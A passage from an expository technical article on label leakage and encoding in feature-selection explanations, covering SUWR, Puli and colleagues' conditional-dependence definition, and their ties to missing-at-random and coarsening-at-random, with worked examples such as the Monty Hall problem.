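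The number of unknowns triples with each extra bit and reaches 59,049 for ten bits, so the method suits only toy problems. It is still useful as a benchmark for other methods. In a ten-bit test, Oosterhuis and colleagues identified leakage in REAL-X and three other methods by showing that these methods outperformed the leak-free optimum.

### Sequential unmasking without reversion

For realistic problems, they propose a procedure called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. It builds up a selection in rounds:

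1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Calculate a probability of stopping from the visible values alone, and stop with that probability.
3. Otherwise, use the visible values to calculate probabilities for what to reveal next, draw one or more hidden features accordingly, and reveal them.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop in any case after a fixed number of rounds, T.

A predictor then estimates the label from the visible values. "Without reversion" means that a feature stays visible once SUWR has revealed it.

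In the first round nothing is visible, so the probabilities are the same for every input. Although this choice is blind, training can find the feature that is most useful to see first. With the three bits, SUWR could always reveal c first, then a if c is 1 or b if c is 0, and then stop. The user could predict the label from those two bits as accurately as from the full input.

The same example shows why SUWR must not hide a feature it has already revealed. If it could hide c at the end, only the relevant bit would remain visible, and the result would be the original leaking selector.

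The proof that SUWR has no leakage considers every way of reaching a given final selection v. There may be several, since SUWR can reveal the same features in different orders. The probability of each way is the product of the probabilities of its decisions. Each decision uses only the values visible at the time, and these all belong to v because features never disappear once revealed. The probability of v is the sum over the different ways, so it depends only on the values in v, which is the condition for no leakage. The procedure also always ends with some selection, so the probabilities of the selections add up to 1 without being divided by a total that depends on hidden features.

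The guarantee comes from how SUWR selects features and does not restrict how it is trained. Oosterhuis and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning. For each training example, they draw a full sequence of T rounds, ignoring the option to stop. They then calculate the prediction error and the penalty after every round and weight them by the probability that SUWR would have stopped there. SUWR is slow because the selector runs once per round. For images, they reduce the number of rounds by revealing patches of nine pixels at a time.

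### Results on the synthetic benchmark

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on six synthetic data sets designed like those in the 2021 experiments, including three in which the sign of the eleventh feature determines which other features matter. They used 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing, and averaged five runs. The table gives the results for these three data sets in order, taken from Lyu's 2025 dissertation, *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, which includes the same experiments. TabNet is a neural network that selects features in several steps. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random case with label 1 above a random case with label 0, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

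| Method | Cases in which it showed the eleventh feature (%) | Relevant features it found (%) | Irrelevant share of what it showed (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5 / 51.0 / 34.0 | 79.2 / 71.9 / 80.1 | 34.7 / 43.6 / 19.9 | 0.781 / 0.788 / 0.876 |
| INVASE | 56.0 / 40.7 / 60.7 | 91.0 / 76.0 / 89.4 | 10.2 / 2.2 / 7.0 | 0.792 / 0.780 / 0.877 |
| TabNet | 99.7 / 98.9 / 100 | 91.5 / 92.5 / 97.5 | 29.5 / 36.2 / 23.6 | 0.789 / 0.791 / 0.870 |
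| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.8 / 97.2 | 41.9 / 52.4 / 8.3 | 0.748 / 0.774 / 0.842 |
| SUWR | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.0 / 99.6 / 97.4 | 20.0 / 20.0 / 0.4 | 0.810 / 0.816 / 0.896 |
| Correct features given | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.818 / 0.823 / 0.902 |

SUWR always revealed the eleventh feature and had the best AUROC of the five methods, close to that of a predictor given exactly the relevant features. On the three simpler data sets, where the relevant features never change, it matched that predictor (0.700, 0.895 and 0.903). On the last data set, it learned to reveal the eleventh feature first, whereas TabNet usually selected it at a later step.

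SUWR's share of irrelevant features is 20.0% on each of the first two data sets in the table, which suggests that it used all five of its allowed rounds nearly every time instead of stopping early. It reveals one feature per round, and in these data sets three features matter when the eleventh is negative and five matter otherwise. A selector that always showed five features, including all the relevant ones, would therefore show two irrelevant ones half the time, for an average of 20%. Avoiding leakage does not require using all five rounds, since SUWR could reveal the eleventh feature first and stop after two more when it is negative. In the third data set, five features always matter, so stopping at the limit gives the right number.

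The other methods' scores also depend on their settings. Ellinson and colleagues later used a benchmark that includes a data set with the same formulas as the first of these three. On that data set, a median of 15% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% in the table. Their own method, Hide&Seek, found 99% of the relevant features, and 4% of the features it selected were irrelevant. They did not test SUWR, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

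The method without leakage predicts best, even though leakage provides extra information. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest this is because leakage gives a model more ways to overfit, meaning to learn patterns that hold only in the training data. Results on the simpler data sets cast some doubt on this as the main explanation. On the second one, INVASE selected all the relevant features and no irrelevant ones, so its selection was the same for every input and could not leak anything. Its AUROC was still lower than SUWR's (0.873 against 0.895), by about as much as on the first and third data sets in the table, where INVASE probably did leak. Differences in how the predictors were built and trained could account for much of the gap.

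### Results on images

They also compared SUWR with REAL-X and a concrete autoencoder on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The concrete autoencoder chooses one fixed set of pixels for the whole data set. At the same number of pixels or patches, SUWR was the most accurate on both data sets. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more accurate with six patches than the concrete autoencoder was with ten. On MNIST, its advantage over the concrete autoencoder almost vanished above thirty pixels. REAL-X was less accurate than the concrete autoencoder on both, even though it could adapt its choice to each image.

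Because SUWR reveals features in rounds, a user can also follow how the prediction develops. In one example from Lyu, after two patches of an image of a sandal, the predictor gave boot a probability of 54% and sandal 44%. The third patch raised the probability of sandal to 94%, and after the fifth patch, SUWR had a 99% probability of stopping. In another example, three patches of a handwritten 3 left only 3 and 8 as plausible digits. After a fourth patch, which was blank, the prediction was 3. When the researchers filled that patch with grey pixels, the prediction changed to 8. A blank patch can therefore be legitimate evidence, provided the user sees it and SUWR's choice of it did not depend on its being blank.

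### The conjecture about SUWR

SUWR never leaks, but it might not be able to reproduce every leak-free selector. The example with exactly one feature equal to 1 is such a case. SUWR has to choose its first feature before seeing any values, and if that feature turns out to be 0, SUWR cannot hide it again.

Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that such cases arise only when some combinations of feature values are impossible. If every combination can occur, they propose, any method that selects features without leakage gives the same probabilities as some version of SUWR, even if SUWR reveals only one feature per round. In that sense, SUWR would be the only way to select features without leakage.

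Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand report a solution for two binary features. To see how one works, let n be the probability that a leak-free selector shows nothing, f(a) the probability that it shows only a, and g(b) the probability that it shows only b. Let F and G be the largest values of f and g. Since every combination of feature values is possible, some input has both the a that gives F and the b that gives G. The probabilities for that input cannot add up to more than 1, so n + F + G ≤ 1.

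SUWR can therefore stop immediately with probability n, reveal a first with probability p ≥ F, or reveal b first with probability q ≥ G, where p + q = 1 − n. After revealing a, it stops with probability f(a)/p, and after revealing b, it stops with probability g(b)/q. If it does not stop, it reveals the other feature. Each selection then has the same probability as under the original selector.

With more features, SUWR has to pass through intermediate selections, and it must reach each one often enough to supply all the selections that build on it. Oosterhuis and colleagues derived an upper and a lower limit on the probability of revealing each feature and showed that the two are compatible when every combination is possible. They could not prove that the lower limit never exceeds 1. If it did, no valid probability would satisfy it. Lyu's dissertation left the question open in February 2025,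 but the theory of missing data contains the same condition and offers a way to test the conjecture.

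## Encoding as conditional dependence: the definition of Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath

Label leakage is a gap between two probabilities of the label, one given the selected values and one given the whole explanation. At NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in December 2024, Puli and colleagues presented a definition that starts from the selector's choice instead. For a selection v, let E_v be 1 if the selector chose v and 0 if it chose anything else. A selector encodes if there is a set S of explanations such that

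1. the selector produces an explanation in S with positive probability, and
2. for every explanation (v, u) in S, the label y and E_v are dependent given x_v = u.

*Demystifying Encoding*, an abstract of the same work under an earlier title, puts this in plain words: the identity of the explanation gives information about the target beyond what the selected values give.

The definition includes the set S because a selector can encode in some cases and not in others. For example, the three-bit selector modelled on the proof of Ellinson and colleagues always shows the relevant bit, but shows c only when c is 0. When c is 0, the user sees b and c, and the choice of features adds no information beyond their values. When c is 1, the user sees only a, and the absence of c is informative. S consists of the explanations that show only a. These occur half the time, so the selector encodes.

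The requirement of positive probability matters only for continuous inputs. Suppose a selector always shows a patient's blood pressure, except that it shows heart rate if the patient's temperature is exactly 37°C. Showing heart rate would reveal the temperature, but a continuous temperature has probability zero of being exactly 37°C, so this exception does not count as encoding. With discrete inputs, every explanation that can occur has positive probability, so one explanation with the dependence is enough for encoding.

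The indicator E_v records only whether the selector chose v, not what it chose instead. This matches what the user learns from an explanation. Using the full selection e(x) in its place would give wrong results. Suppose a fourth fair bit, r, is unrelated to the label. If r is 0, the selector shows nothing. If r is 1, it shows a, and it also shows c when a is 0. A user who sees nothing learns only that r is 0, and a user who sees the value of a learns nothing more about the label from knowing that r is 1. So no explanation tells the user anything about the label beyond the values it shows. But the full selection would be informative about the label to someone who had seen no values, because the selector shows a alone only when a is 1. A definition based on e(x) would therefore count this selector as encoding, while the one based on E_v correctly does not.

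### Two conditions for encoding

Puli and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to a test with two conditions. A selector encodes exactly when both hold for some selection v that it makes with positive probability, over a set of selected values u that also has positive probability:

- **Unpredictability:** the selected values do not settle that the selector would choose v, so P(E_v = 1 | x_v = u) is not 1.
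- **Additional information:** the label's probability depends on whether the selector chose v, so P(y | x_v = u and E_v = 1) differs from P(y | x_v = u and E_v = 0).

The proof has two cases. If the selected values determine the selection, E_v is constant and therefore independent of the label. Otherwise, E_v can be either 0 or 1, and the label depends on E_v exactly when the label's probabilities differ between E_v = 0 and E_v = 1.

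A small calculation shows how the conditions work together. Let p be the probability that the selector chose v, given the selected values. The label's probability given the values alone is a weighted average:

P(y | u) = p × P(y | u, chosen) + (1 − p) × P(y | u, not chosen)

Subtracting both sides from P(y | u, chosen) gives

P(y | u, chosen) − P(y | u) = (1 − p) × [P(y | u, chosen) − P(y | u, not chosen)]

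The left side is the gap between what the explanation justifies and what the values justify. The right side has one factor for each condition, so the gap is zero if either condition fails.

The table applies the test to four selectors for the three-bit example, in each case for an explanation that shows a = 1. The last selector again uses the irrelevant bit r.

| Selector | Values shown | Probability that the selector would choose these features, given the values | P(y = 1) if it did | P(y = 1) if it did not | Encodes? |
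|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit only | a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| c and the relevant bit | a = 1, c = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | cannot happen | No |
| Always a | a = 1 | 1 | 0.7 | cannot happen | No |
| a if r is 1, b if r is 0 | a = 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |

For the first selector, the gap is (1 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, which matches the earlier difference between 0.7 and 0.9. When a is 0, the label is 1 with probability 0.1 if the selector showed a and 0.5 if it did not. The same probabilities hold for b, so all four explanations that this selector can produce belong to S.

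The other three selectors avoid encoding in different ways. One shows c, which explains its choice between a and b. Another always makes the same selection, so there is no choice to explain. The third chooses based on r, which the user never sees, so its choice remains unexplained, but that choice has no bearing on the label.

### Encoding by position

Before this definition, researchers had described encoding through separate examples. Puli and colleagues sort these into three kinds and give a formal construction of each that satisfies their definition.

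In position-based encoding, the location of the selected feature encodes the label, as in the pneumonia rule and the one-pixel digits. The example uses photographs of dogs and cats in which the full image determines the label. Two pixels in the top-left corner always show background, so their values are independent of the label. The selector picks the first pixel for a dog and the second for a cat.

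The probability that the selector chose the first pixel, given that pixel's value, is the share of dogs in the data. This is less than 1, so unpredictability holds. The image shows a dog with probability 1 if the selector chose the first pixel and with probability 0 otherwise. This is the largest possible difference, so additional information holds too.

### Encoding by prediction

A less obvious kind of encoding occurs when a selector predicts the label from the whole input and then shows the feature that best supports that label. That feature may be good evidence in general but irrelevant for that input.

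The idea comes from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a deliberately bad explainer for film reviews. The explainer obtains a model's predicted label, then picks the words in the review most characteristic of that label, based on how often each word appears in training reviews with each label. It doesn't examine how the model reached its prediction. Even one word per review was enough to recover the predicted label every time.

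Puli and colleagues illustrate the problem with two review templates. The first calls the writer's day terrible, then calls the film either good or not great. The second calls the film either not great or terrible, then calls the day not great. The table gives the four possible reviews in shortened form, along with a selector that shows "terrible" whenever the film was bad and the review contains that word.

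| Review | Opinion of the film | Selector shows |
|---|---|---|
| Day terrible, film good | Positive | "good" |
| Day terrible, film not great | Negative | "terrible" |
| Film not great, day not great | Negative | "not great" |
| Film terrible, day not great | Negative | "terrible" |

In the second review, the selector detects that the film was not great but selects the word that describes the day. "Terrible" is the fourth word in both templates, so its position does not reveal which template the writer used.

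If the four reviews are equally likely, a review with "terrible" in fourth place is negative with probability 2/3, because three reviews have the word there and one of them is positive. The selector shows the word only in the two negative ones. A review is therefore certainly negative if the selector shows the word, and certainly positive if the word is there but the selector doesn't show it. Both conditions hold, and the gap is (1 − 2/3) × (1 − 0) = 1/3.

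The preference for "terrible" has to come from ordinary English. Puli and colleagues note that "terrible" signals a bad opinion there more often than "not great" does. In these four reviews alone, "not great" would be the better evidence, because every review that contains it is negative.

Their formal version of the selector calculates P(y = 1 | x) from the whole input. If this is above one half, the selector shows the single feature whose value gives the highest probability that y is 1. Otherwise it shows the feature whose value gives the lowest. They then state conditions on the data under which the selector shows some feature k exactly when P(y = 1 | x) is at least a threshold ρ, and the value of k alone does not determine whether the threshold is met. The average of P(y = 1 | x) is then at least ρ over the inputs for which the selector shows k and below ρ over the rest. Because these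 averages differ, the selector encodes.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the three-bit example shows. The selector shows whichever of a and b matches the likely label, and we let it show a when both match. If a is 1, the selector shows a for all four possible inputs except [1, 0, 0], where the likely label is 0 and only b matches it. Given a = 1, the label is therefore 1 with probability 0.9 if the selector showed a and 0.1 if it did not. So the selector encodes, even though it also shows a for some inputs whose likely label is 0, which the formal construction does not allow.

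Choosing the best-supporting feature does not always lead to encoding. If only one feature is relevant to the label, the selector chooses that feature every time, and a constant selection cannot encode.

Hsia and colleagues had proposed a definition based on how the explanation is produced. Under it, an explanation encodes the prediction if its maker used only the predicted label and had no other access to the model. An explanation can meet either this definition or conditional dependence without meeting the other. The three-bit selector that shows only the relevant bit uses c and never the predicted label, so it doesn't meet their definition, yet its selection partly reveals the label. Conversely, suppose that exactly one of three features is 1 and the label is that feature's position. A selector that receives the predicted label and shows that feature meets their definition. But a user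 who sees that the second feature is 1 can already tell that the label is 2, so the selection adds no information.

### Encoding by a hidden control-flow feature

Puli and colleagues call it marginal encoding when a selector shows the features that a control-flow feature points to but omits the control-flow feature itself. The troponin example from Jethani and colleagues and the three-bit selector that shows only the relevant bit are both examples of marginal encoding.

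The general construction has a binary control-flow feature and two different sets of features, U and V. The label depends on the features in U when the control-flow feature is 1 and on those in V when it is 0. The selector shows whichever set the label depends on, so it chooses U exactly when the control-flow feature is 1.

The construction needs two assumptions. First, the values in U must not reveal the control-flow feature, which gives unpredictability. Second, for some values in U that occur with positive probability, the label's probability must depend on whether the control-flow feature is 1 or 0, which gives additional information. If the values in U did reveal the control-flow feature, hiding it would lose no information. For example, if doctors ordered cardiac imaging only for patients with abnormal troponin, the reader could infer abnormal troponin from the existence of a cardiac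 image.

The three kinds can overlap. In the three-bit example, suppose the prediction-based selector breaks ties by choosing the relevant bit. When a and b differ, the bit that matches the likely label is always the relevant one. When they are equal, the tie rule selects the relevant bit, so the prediction-based selector is identical to the marginal one. The names describe different ways encoding can arise, but the definition does not depend on them and also applies to selectors that fit none of the three.

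Puli and colleagues also checked the two conditions numerically, using one selector of each kind. They added two irrelevant fair bits to the three original bits. The position-based selector selected one irrelevant bit if the label was probably 1 and the other if it was probably 0. Decision trees fitted to 1,000 samples predicted from the selected values whether the selector had made a given selection. Their accuracy was 61% for the position-based selector and 51% for the other two, so the values did not determine the selection. The estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's probabilities with and without the selection was 0.88 for position, 0.18 for prediction and 0.20 for marginal encoding. The exact figure for position is 1.76, twice the estimate, but the test requires only a nonzero divergence.

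### An attention map as a selector

The definition also applies to explanations taken from a model's internal workings. Many neural networks use attention, which assigns a weight to each part of the input, and people often treat the part with the largest weight as the explanation.

Puli and colleagues describe a small attention model whose input has three numbers. The third is +1 or −1 and determines whether the label depends on the first number or the second. According to their derivation, the model can predict as well as possible while giving all its attention to the first number in one case and to the second in the other. The third number would then never get the largest weight, so the explanation would hide this control-flow feature.

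As printed, however, the example does not meet their definition. In their data, the first number is 1 or 2 when the third is +1, and 0 when the third is −1. A user who sees a first number of 1 or 2 can therefore infer that the third is +1 and that the selector would show the first, so the example fails the unpredictability condition. If the first number is 1, for instance, the label is 1 with probability 0.73 whether or not the user knows about the selection.

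The concern is still reasonable, because the problem is the choice of data. In the three-bit example, if attention fell on a when c is 1 and on b when c is 0, the explanation would be the same as the marginal selector's, and it would encode.

### What you see is what you get

If a selector does not encode, then for all explanations except a set of probability zero,

P(y | explanation is (v, u)) = P(y | x_v = u)

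With a non-encoding explanation, a user can predict the label from the values shown and ignore how the selector chose them. Puli and colleagues call this the "what you see is what you get" property. It helps in the search for good explanations, because if a non-encoding explanation predicts the label well, its predictive power must come from the values it shows.

The property does not guarantee that those values are useful. In the three-bit example, a selector that always shows c does not encode, but seeing c leaves both labels equally likely. The property also does not guarantee that the hidden features are irrelevant. A selector that always shows a does not encode either, although b determines the label half the time and c determines when it does.

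Puli and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a non-encoding explanation contains all the informative inputs used to produce it. Taken literally, this is not quite right. Consider a selector that shows c if a and b differ and shows nothing if they are equal. It uses both a and b, and each of them is informative about the label, since either one alone moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. Yet the selector never shows them. It still does not encode, because whether the two bits are equal says nothing about the label:

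- If a and b differ, the label is 1 half the time, whether c is 0 or 1.
- If a and b are equal, they are as likely to be both 1 as both 0, so the label is again 1 half the time.

A non-encoding selector cannot hide information that affected its choice and would change the user's prediction. It can still hide an informative feature if its choice depends only on an aspect of that feature that does not help predict the label.

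The property also concerns only how well the values predict the label, not how the label comes about. Puli and colleagues describe a model that correctly names the winner of a ski competition held three years after the athlete's debut in 2021. An explanation could highlight the words about the three years and the debut, but it would not show that the model had to work out the year 2024 and recall who won. A written account of these steps would be more helpful, but it could also encode the answer in its wording. Puli and colleagues leave extending their work to free text for future research.

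### The same condition as no label leakage

The formula for the gap also proves that encoding and label leakage are equivalent. Label leakage, as Oosterhuis and colleagues define it, means that the gap on the left side is nonzero for some label. Encoding, as Puli and colleagues define it, means that neither factor on the right side is zero, where each factor corresponds to one of the two conditions. Since the two sides are equal, each property implies the other.

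Two differences in the setup do not change this result in substance. Only Puli and colleagues disregard exceptions of probability zero, but this makes no difference for discrete inputs. Only Oosterhuis and colleagues allow random selectors, but these fit into Puli and colleagues' framework if one adds the random draw to the input as an extra feature that the selector never selects.

Puli and colleagues use "label leakage" in another sense, which can cause confusion. They mean explanations produced with access to the observed label as well as the input, which they describe as similar to encoding but leave for later work. They do not cite the paper by Oosterhuis and colleagues, so the two groups seem to have reached the same condition separately.

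The form of the definition that compares two label probabilities shows directly how far an explanation can mislead a user. Conditional dependence is standard in statistics and has established tests and measures, one of which Puli and colleagues use to build ENCODE-METER, their score for encoding.

### An irrelevant coin

A selector can leak a feature without encoding. One example is the selector that shows a if r is 1 and b if r is 0, where r is a fair bit unrelated to everything else. A user who sees a can infer that r is 1, although the selector never shows r. The probability that r is 1 has gone from 0.5 to 1, which is feature leakage. But given a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7 whether or not the user knows r, so there is no encoding.

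Puli and colleagues include a continuous version of this example in their appendix. The input has four numbers. The third determines whether the first or the second carries a noisy copy of the label, and the fourth is pure noise. A selector encodes if it uses the third number to choose between the first and the second, but not if it chooses according to whether the fourth is positive. They include the additional-information condition in their test to exclude such harmless cases.

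Under the definitions of Oosterhuis and colleagues, the selector leaks a hidden feature if the coin r is one of the recorded features. If the selector tosses the coin itself, there is no hidden feature to leak, so the same pattern of selections counts as leak-free. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath's definition of encoding gives the same result in both cases.

Oosterhuis and colleagues claim that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated. The coin is a second counterexample to this claim, after the selector that shows c only when c is 0. A defender of the claim could reply that it was meant for data in which every feature is correlated with the label on its own, and that neither c nor r is.

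The claim fails under that reading too. Suppose we drop c from the three-bit data, leaving only a and b. Averaging over c gives the probabilities in the table, where each row has probability 1/4. Each feature is now correlated with the label, because its being 1 raises the probability that y is 1 from 0.5 to 0.7. The selector shows both bits when they differ and neither when they are equal.

| a | b | Probability that y = 1 | Selector shows |
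|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | nothing |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | both bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | both bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | nothing |

An empty explanation reveals that a and b are equal, which is feature leakage, but the label's probability stays at (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5, the same as before the user learned anything. When the selector shows both bits, its choice adds no information because the bits' values already determine it. There is no label leakage in either case.

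The reason is that changes in the probabilities of the hidden values can cancel out. If the selector uses only the features, the two kinds of leakage are related by

P(y | u, chosen) − P(y | u) = Σ P(y | u, w) × [P(w | u, chosen) − P(w | u)]

where the sum runs over the possible hidden values w. Feature leakage means that at least one of the differences in square brackets is not zero. Label leakage means that the whole sum is not zero for some label. In the example, the empty explanation raises the probability of [0, 0] and of [1, 1] by 0.25 each and lowers that of [0, 1] and [1, 0] by the same amount. For y = 1, the sum is

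0.25 × (0.1 + 0.9) − 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0

An exact cancellation like this depends on the symmetry of the numbers. If the probability for [1, 1] were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the empty explanation would lower the probability that y is 1 from 0.475 to 0.45, and the selector would encode. In real data, a selector that leaks hidden features relevant to the label will therefore usually leak something about the label too, though perhaps only a little. The claim is a reasonable rule of thumb for such features, but it is not a theorem, and it is a poor guide for irrelevant features like r.

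None of the proofs by Oosterhuis and colleagues depends on the claim. But their combined condition is stricter than it needs to be just to prevent encoding. It would force a selector that shows exactly one feature to choose blindly, whereas the definition of Puli and colleagues lets the selector switch between a and b according to r.

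## The same condition in the theory of missing data

For decades before Oosterhuis and colleagues derived the no-leakage condition, statisticians had used it as an assumption about incomplete data, which they call "missing at random".

Most data sets have gaps, because patients drop out of trials or skip tests. An analyst would like to work with the remaining values and ignore the process that removed the others. In 1976 Donald Rubin gave a condition under which this is safe. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, writes it in this form:

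P(M = m | X = x) is the same for every possible x that agrees with the observed values

Here X is the complete record and M is the pattern of gaps, which may depend on the observed values but not on the missing ones. Replacing the pattern of gaps with the selection, the observed values with the selected values, and the missing values with the hidden ones gives the no-leakage condition. The label counts as another value that is always missing, but it doesn't affect the condition because the selector never receives it.

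The two conditions are mathematically identical, though Oosterhuis and colleagues do not cite the literature on missing data, and the two fields have different aims. A statistician wants to estimate a distribution from many incomplete records, while the user of an explanation wants to know what a few values imply about one label. But both want to use the available values without modelling how they became available.

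The name "missing at random" is misleading, as an example from Jaeger shows. A clinic gives every patient one test and gives a second only if the first is positive. If the first is negative, the second result is missing, whatever it would have been. The results are therefore missing at random, even though the first result determines whether the second is missing. A selector that always showed the first result, and showed the second only when the first was positive, would have no leakage for the same reason.

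Rubin also defined a stronger condition, "missing completely at random", under which the pattern of missing values cannot depend on any values, observed or missing. The clinic's data violate it, since the second result is missing after every negative first test and never after a positive one. In explanations, this condition corresponds to choosing features without looking at any values.

Statisticians use several versions of the weaker condition. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that must hold for every pattern of missing values that can occur, which makes it stronger than Rubin's original. It requires the indicator of each pattern to be independent of the missing values, given the observed ones. This indicator corresponds to E_v in the definition of encoding, but avoiding encoding requires E_v to be independent only of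 the label.

### From gaps to sets of possibilities

In 1991 Heitjan and Rubin extended the idea to data that narrow down the truth in other ways, such as an age bracket in place of an exact age. An observation is then a set U of possibilities that includes the true one. The data are "coarsened at random" if

P(U is observed | x) is the same for every x in U

A feature selection is a special case in which U contains every input with the displayed values. For example, with three bits a, b and c, showing a = 1 narrows the eight possible inputs to four.

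Jaeger distinguishes between "U has occurred", which means only that the truth lies in U, and "U is observed". For a selection, the first corresponds to the values alone and the second to the whole explanation. Coarsening at random is the condition under which the difference does not matter.

Grünwald and Halpern list several equivalent forms of the condition in *Updating Probabilities* and credit the result to *Coarsening at random* by Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997). In one form, the probabilities given that U is observed equal those given that U has occurred. Another is a conditional independence, and a third compares pairs of possibilities within U. All three forms also appear in the papers on explanations, applied to the label, the hidden features or both.

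Gill and colleagues also proved that, when the number of possibilities is finite, no distribution of observations can rule out coarsening at random. Some distribution of complete data, combined with a process that satisfies the condition, would always produce the same distribution of observations.

Similarly, explanations and correct labels may not be enough to tell whether a selector leaks information. The three-bit selector that shows only the relevant bit shows a half the time and b half the time, and the displayed bit matches the label in 90% of cases. The same proportions of explanations and labels would occur in different data where a and b each match the label 90% of the time and the selector picks one at random with equal probability, but that selector leaks nothing. Distinguishing the two cases requires the hidden values, which reveal that a matches the label only 70% of the time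 overall in the original data.

### The Monty Hall problem

Grünwald and Halpern use the condition to analyse the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. The contestant may now switch to door 2.

The Monty Hall problem is an example of feature selection. The features are the contents of the three doors, the host is the selector, and the label is whether the car is behind door 1. The host never opens door 1 or the door with the car. Suppose the host tosses a fair coin to choose between doors 2 and 3 when both hide goats.

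| Car behind | Probability | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

If the contestant learns only that door 3 hides a goat, the last row is ruled out and the other two remain equally likely. Door 1 then has the car with probability 1/2, so there is no reason to switch.

But the contestant also knows that the host chose to open door 3. This was certain if the car was behind door 2 and had only an even chance if it was behind door 1, so

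P(car behind door 1 | host opened door 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

Door 2 has the car with probability 2/3, and the contestant should switch.

By the definition of encoding, the host's choice encodes. Given that door 3 hides a goat, the host opens it with probability 3/4, so the displayed value does not settle the choice. If the host opens door 2 instead, even though door 3 also hides a goat, the car is certainly behind door 1. The formula for the gap gives

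(1 − 3/4) × (1/3 − 1) = −1/6

which is the difference between 1/3 and 1/2. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) traces the mistake to the sample space. A list of the three possible positions of the car has no place for what the host does, so conditioning on that list ignores the host's choice.

Changing how the host chooses between two goats would not help. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If door 3 opens, door 1 has the car with probability q/(1 + q), which is 1/2 only when q is 1. If door 2 opens, the probability is (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 1/2 only when q is 0. So for any q, the opening of at least one of these doors gives information about the car beyond the fact that the opened door has a goat behind it.

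### A host who leaks nothing

The leak comes from the host's refusal to open the contestant's door. Suppose the host ignored the contestant's pick of door 1 and tossed a fair coin to choose between the two doors with goats, even if door 1 was one of them. The host would then open door 3 with probability 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. A contestant who saw a goat behind door 3 could correctly give door 1 a probability of 1/2. This host always uses knowledge of the car's position to avoid the car, but the choice of door 3 reveals only that the car is not there.

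In the language of coarsening, there are three possibilities, and the observer learns one of the two pairs that contain the true one, chosen by a fair coin. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random*, attribute this example to the 1997 paper by Gill and colleagues. It shows that one simple recipe doesn't produce every process that is coarsened at random. The recipe divides the possibilities into non-overlapping sets, picks one division at random without looking at the truth, and reports the set that contains the truth. It can't produce this process, because any two of the three pairs overlap.

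SUWR cannot reproduce this host's choices either, because its blind first step would sometimes open the door with the car. This example does not refute the conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector, because the conjecture covers only data in which every combination of feature values is possible, and here exactly one door has a car.

### Three bits in a circle

Three independent fair bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, arranged clockwise around a circle, are enough to refute the conjecture. If the bits are not all equal, exactly one pair of neighbours reads 0 then 1 clockwise, and the selector shows that pair. If they are all equal, it shows all three.

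| Input | Selection | Selected values | All inputs with these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | [1, 1, 1] | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 000 |
| 001 | [0, 1, 1] | x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 001, 101 |
| 010 | [1, 1, 0] | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 010, 011 |
| 011 | [1, 1, 0] | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 010, 011 |
| 100 | [1, 0, 1] | x₃ = 0, x₁ = 1 | 100, 110 |
| 101 | [0, 1, 1] | x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 001, 101 |
| 110 | [1, 0, 1] | x₃ = 0, x₁ = 1 | 100, 110 |
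| 111 | [1, 1, 1] | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 111 |

In every row, all the inputs in the last column get the same explanation. The selection therefore depends only on the values it shows, and the selector has no leakage. The five different explanations divide the eight inputs into non-overlapping sets. Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random holds in this case whatever the probabilities of the inputs, so the circle rule would remain leak-free even if the bits were biased or correlated.

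SUWR cannot reproduce this rule. It must reveal at least one bit, because the rule never selects the empty set, and its first choice cannot depend on any of the values. If it ever reveals x₁ first, it will sometimes do so for the input 001, where the rule hides x₁. Revealing x₂ first fails in the same way for 100, and revealing x₃ first fails for 010. Revealing several bits at once also fails, because any group includes at least one of these three. All eight inputs are possible, so the example meets the conjecture's assumption, and the conjecture is false.

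In the first round of the circle example, the lower limit on the probability of revealing each bit is 0, because the rule never shows a bit alone. The upper limit is also 0, because for each bit there is an input for which the rule certainly hides it. The limits are compatible, but they force all three probabilities to be 0, and the probabilities must add up to 1. This failure differs from the one that Oosterhuis and colleagues could not exclude, in which the lower limit on the probability of revealing a feature exceeds 1.

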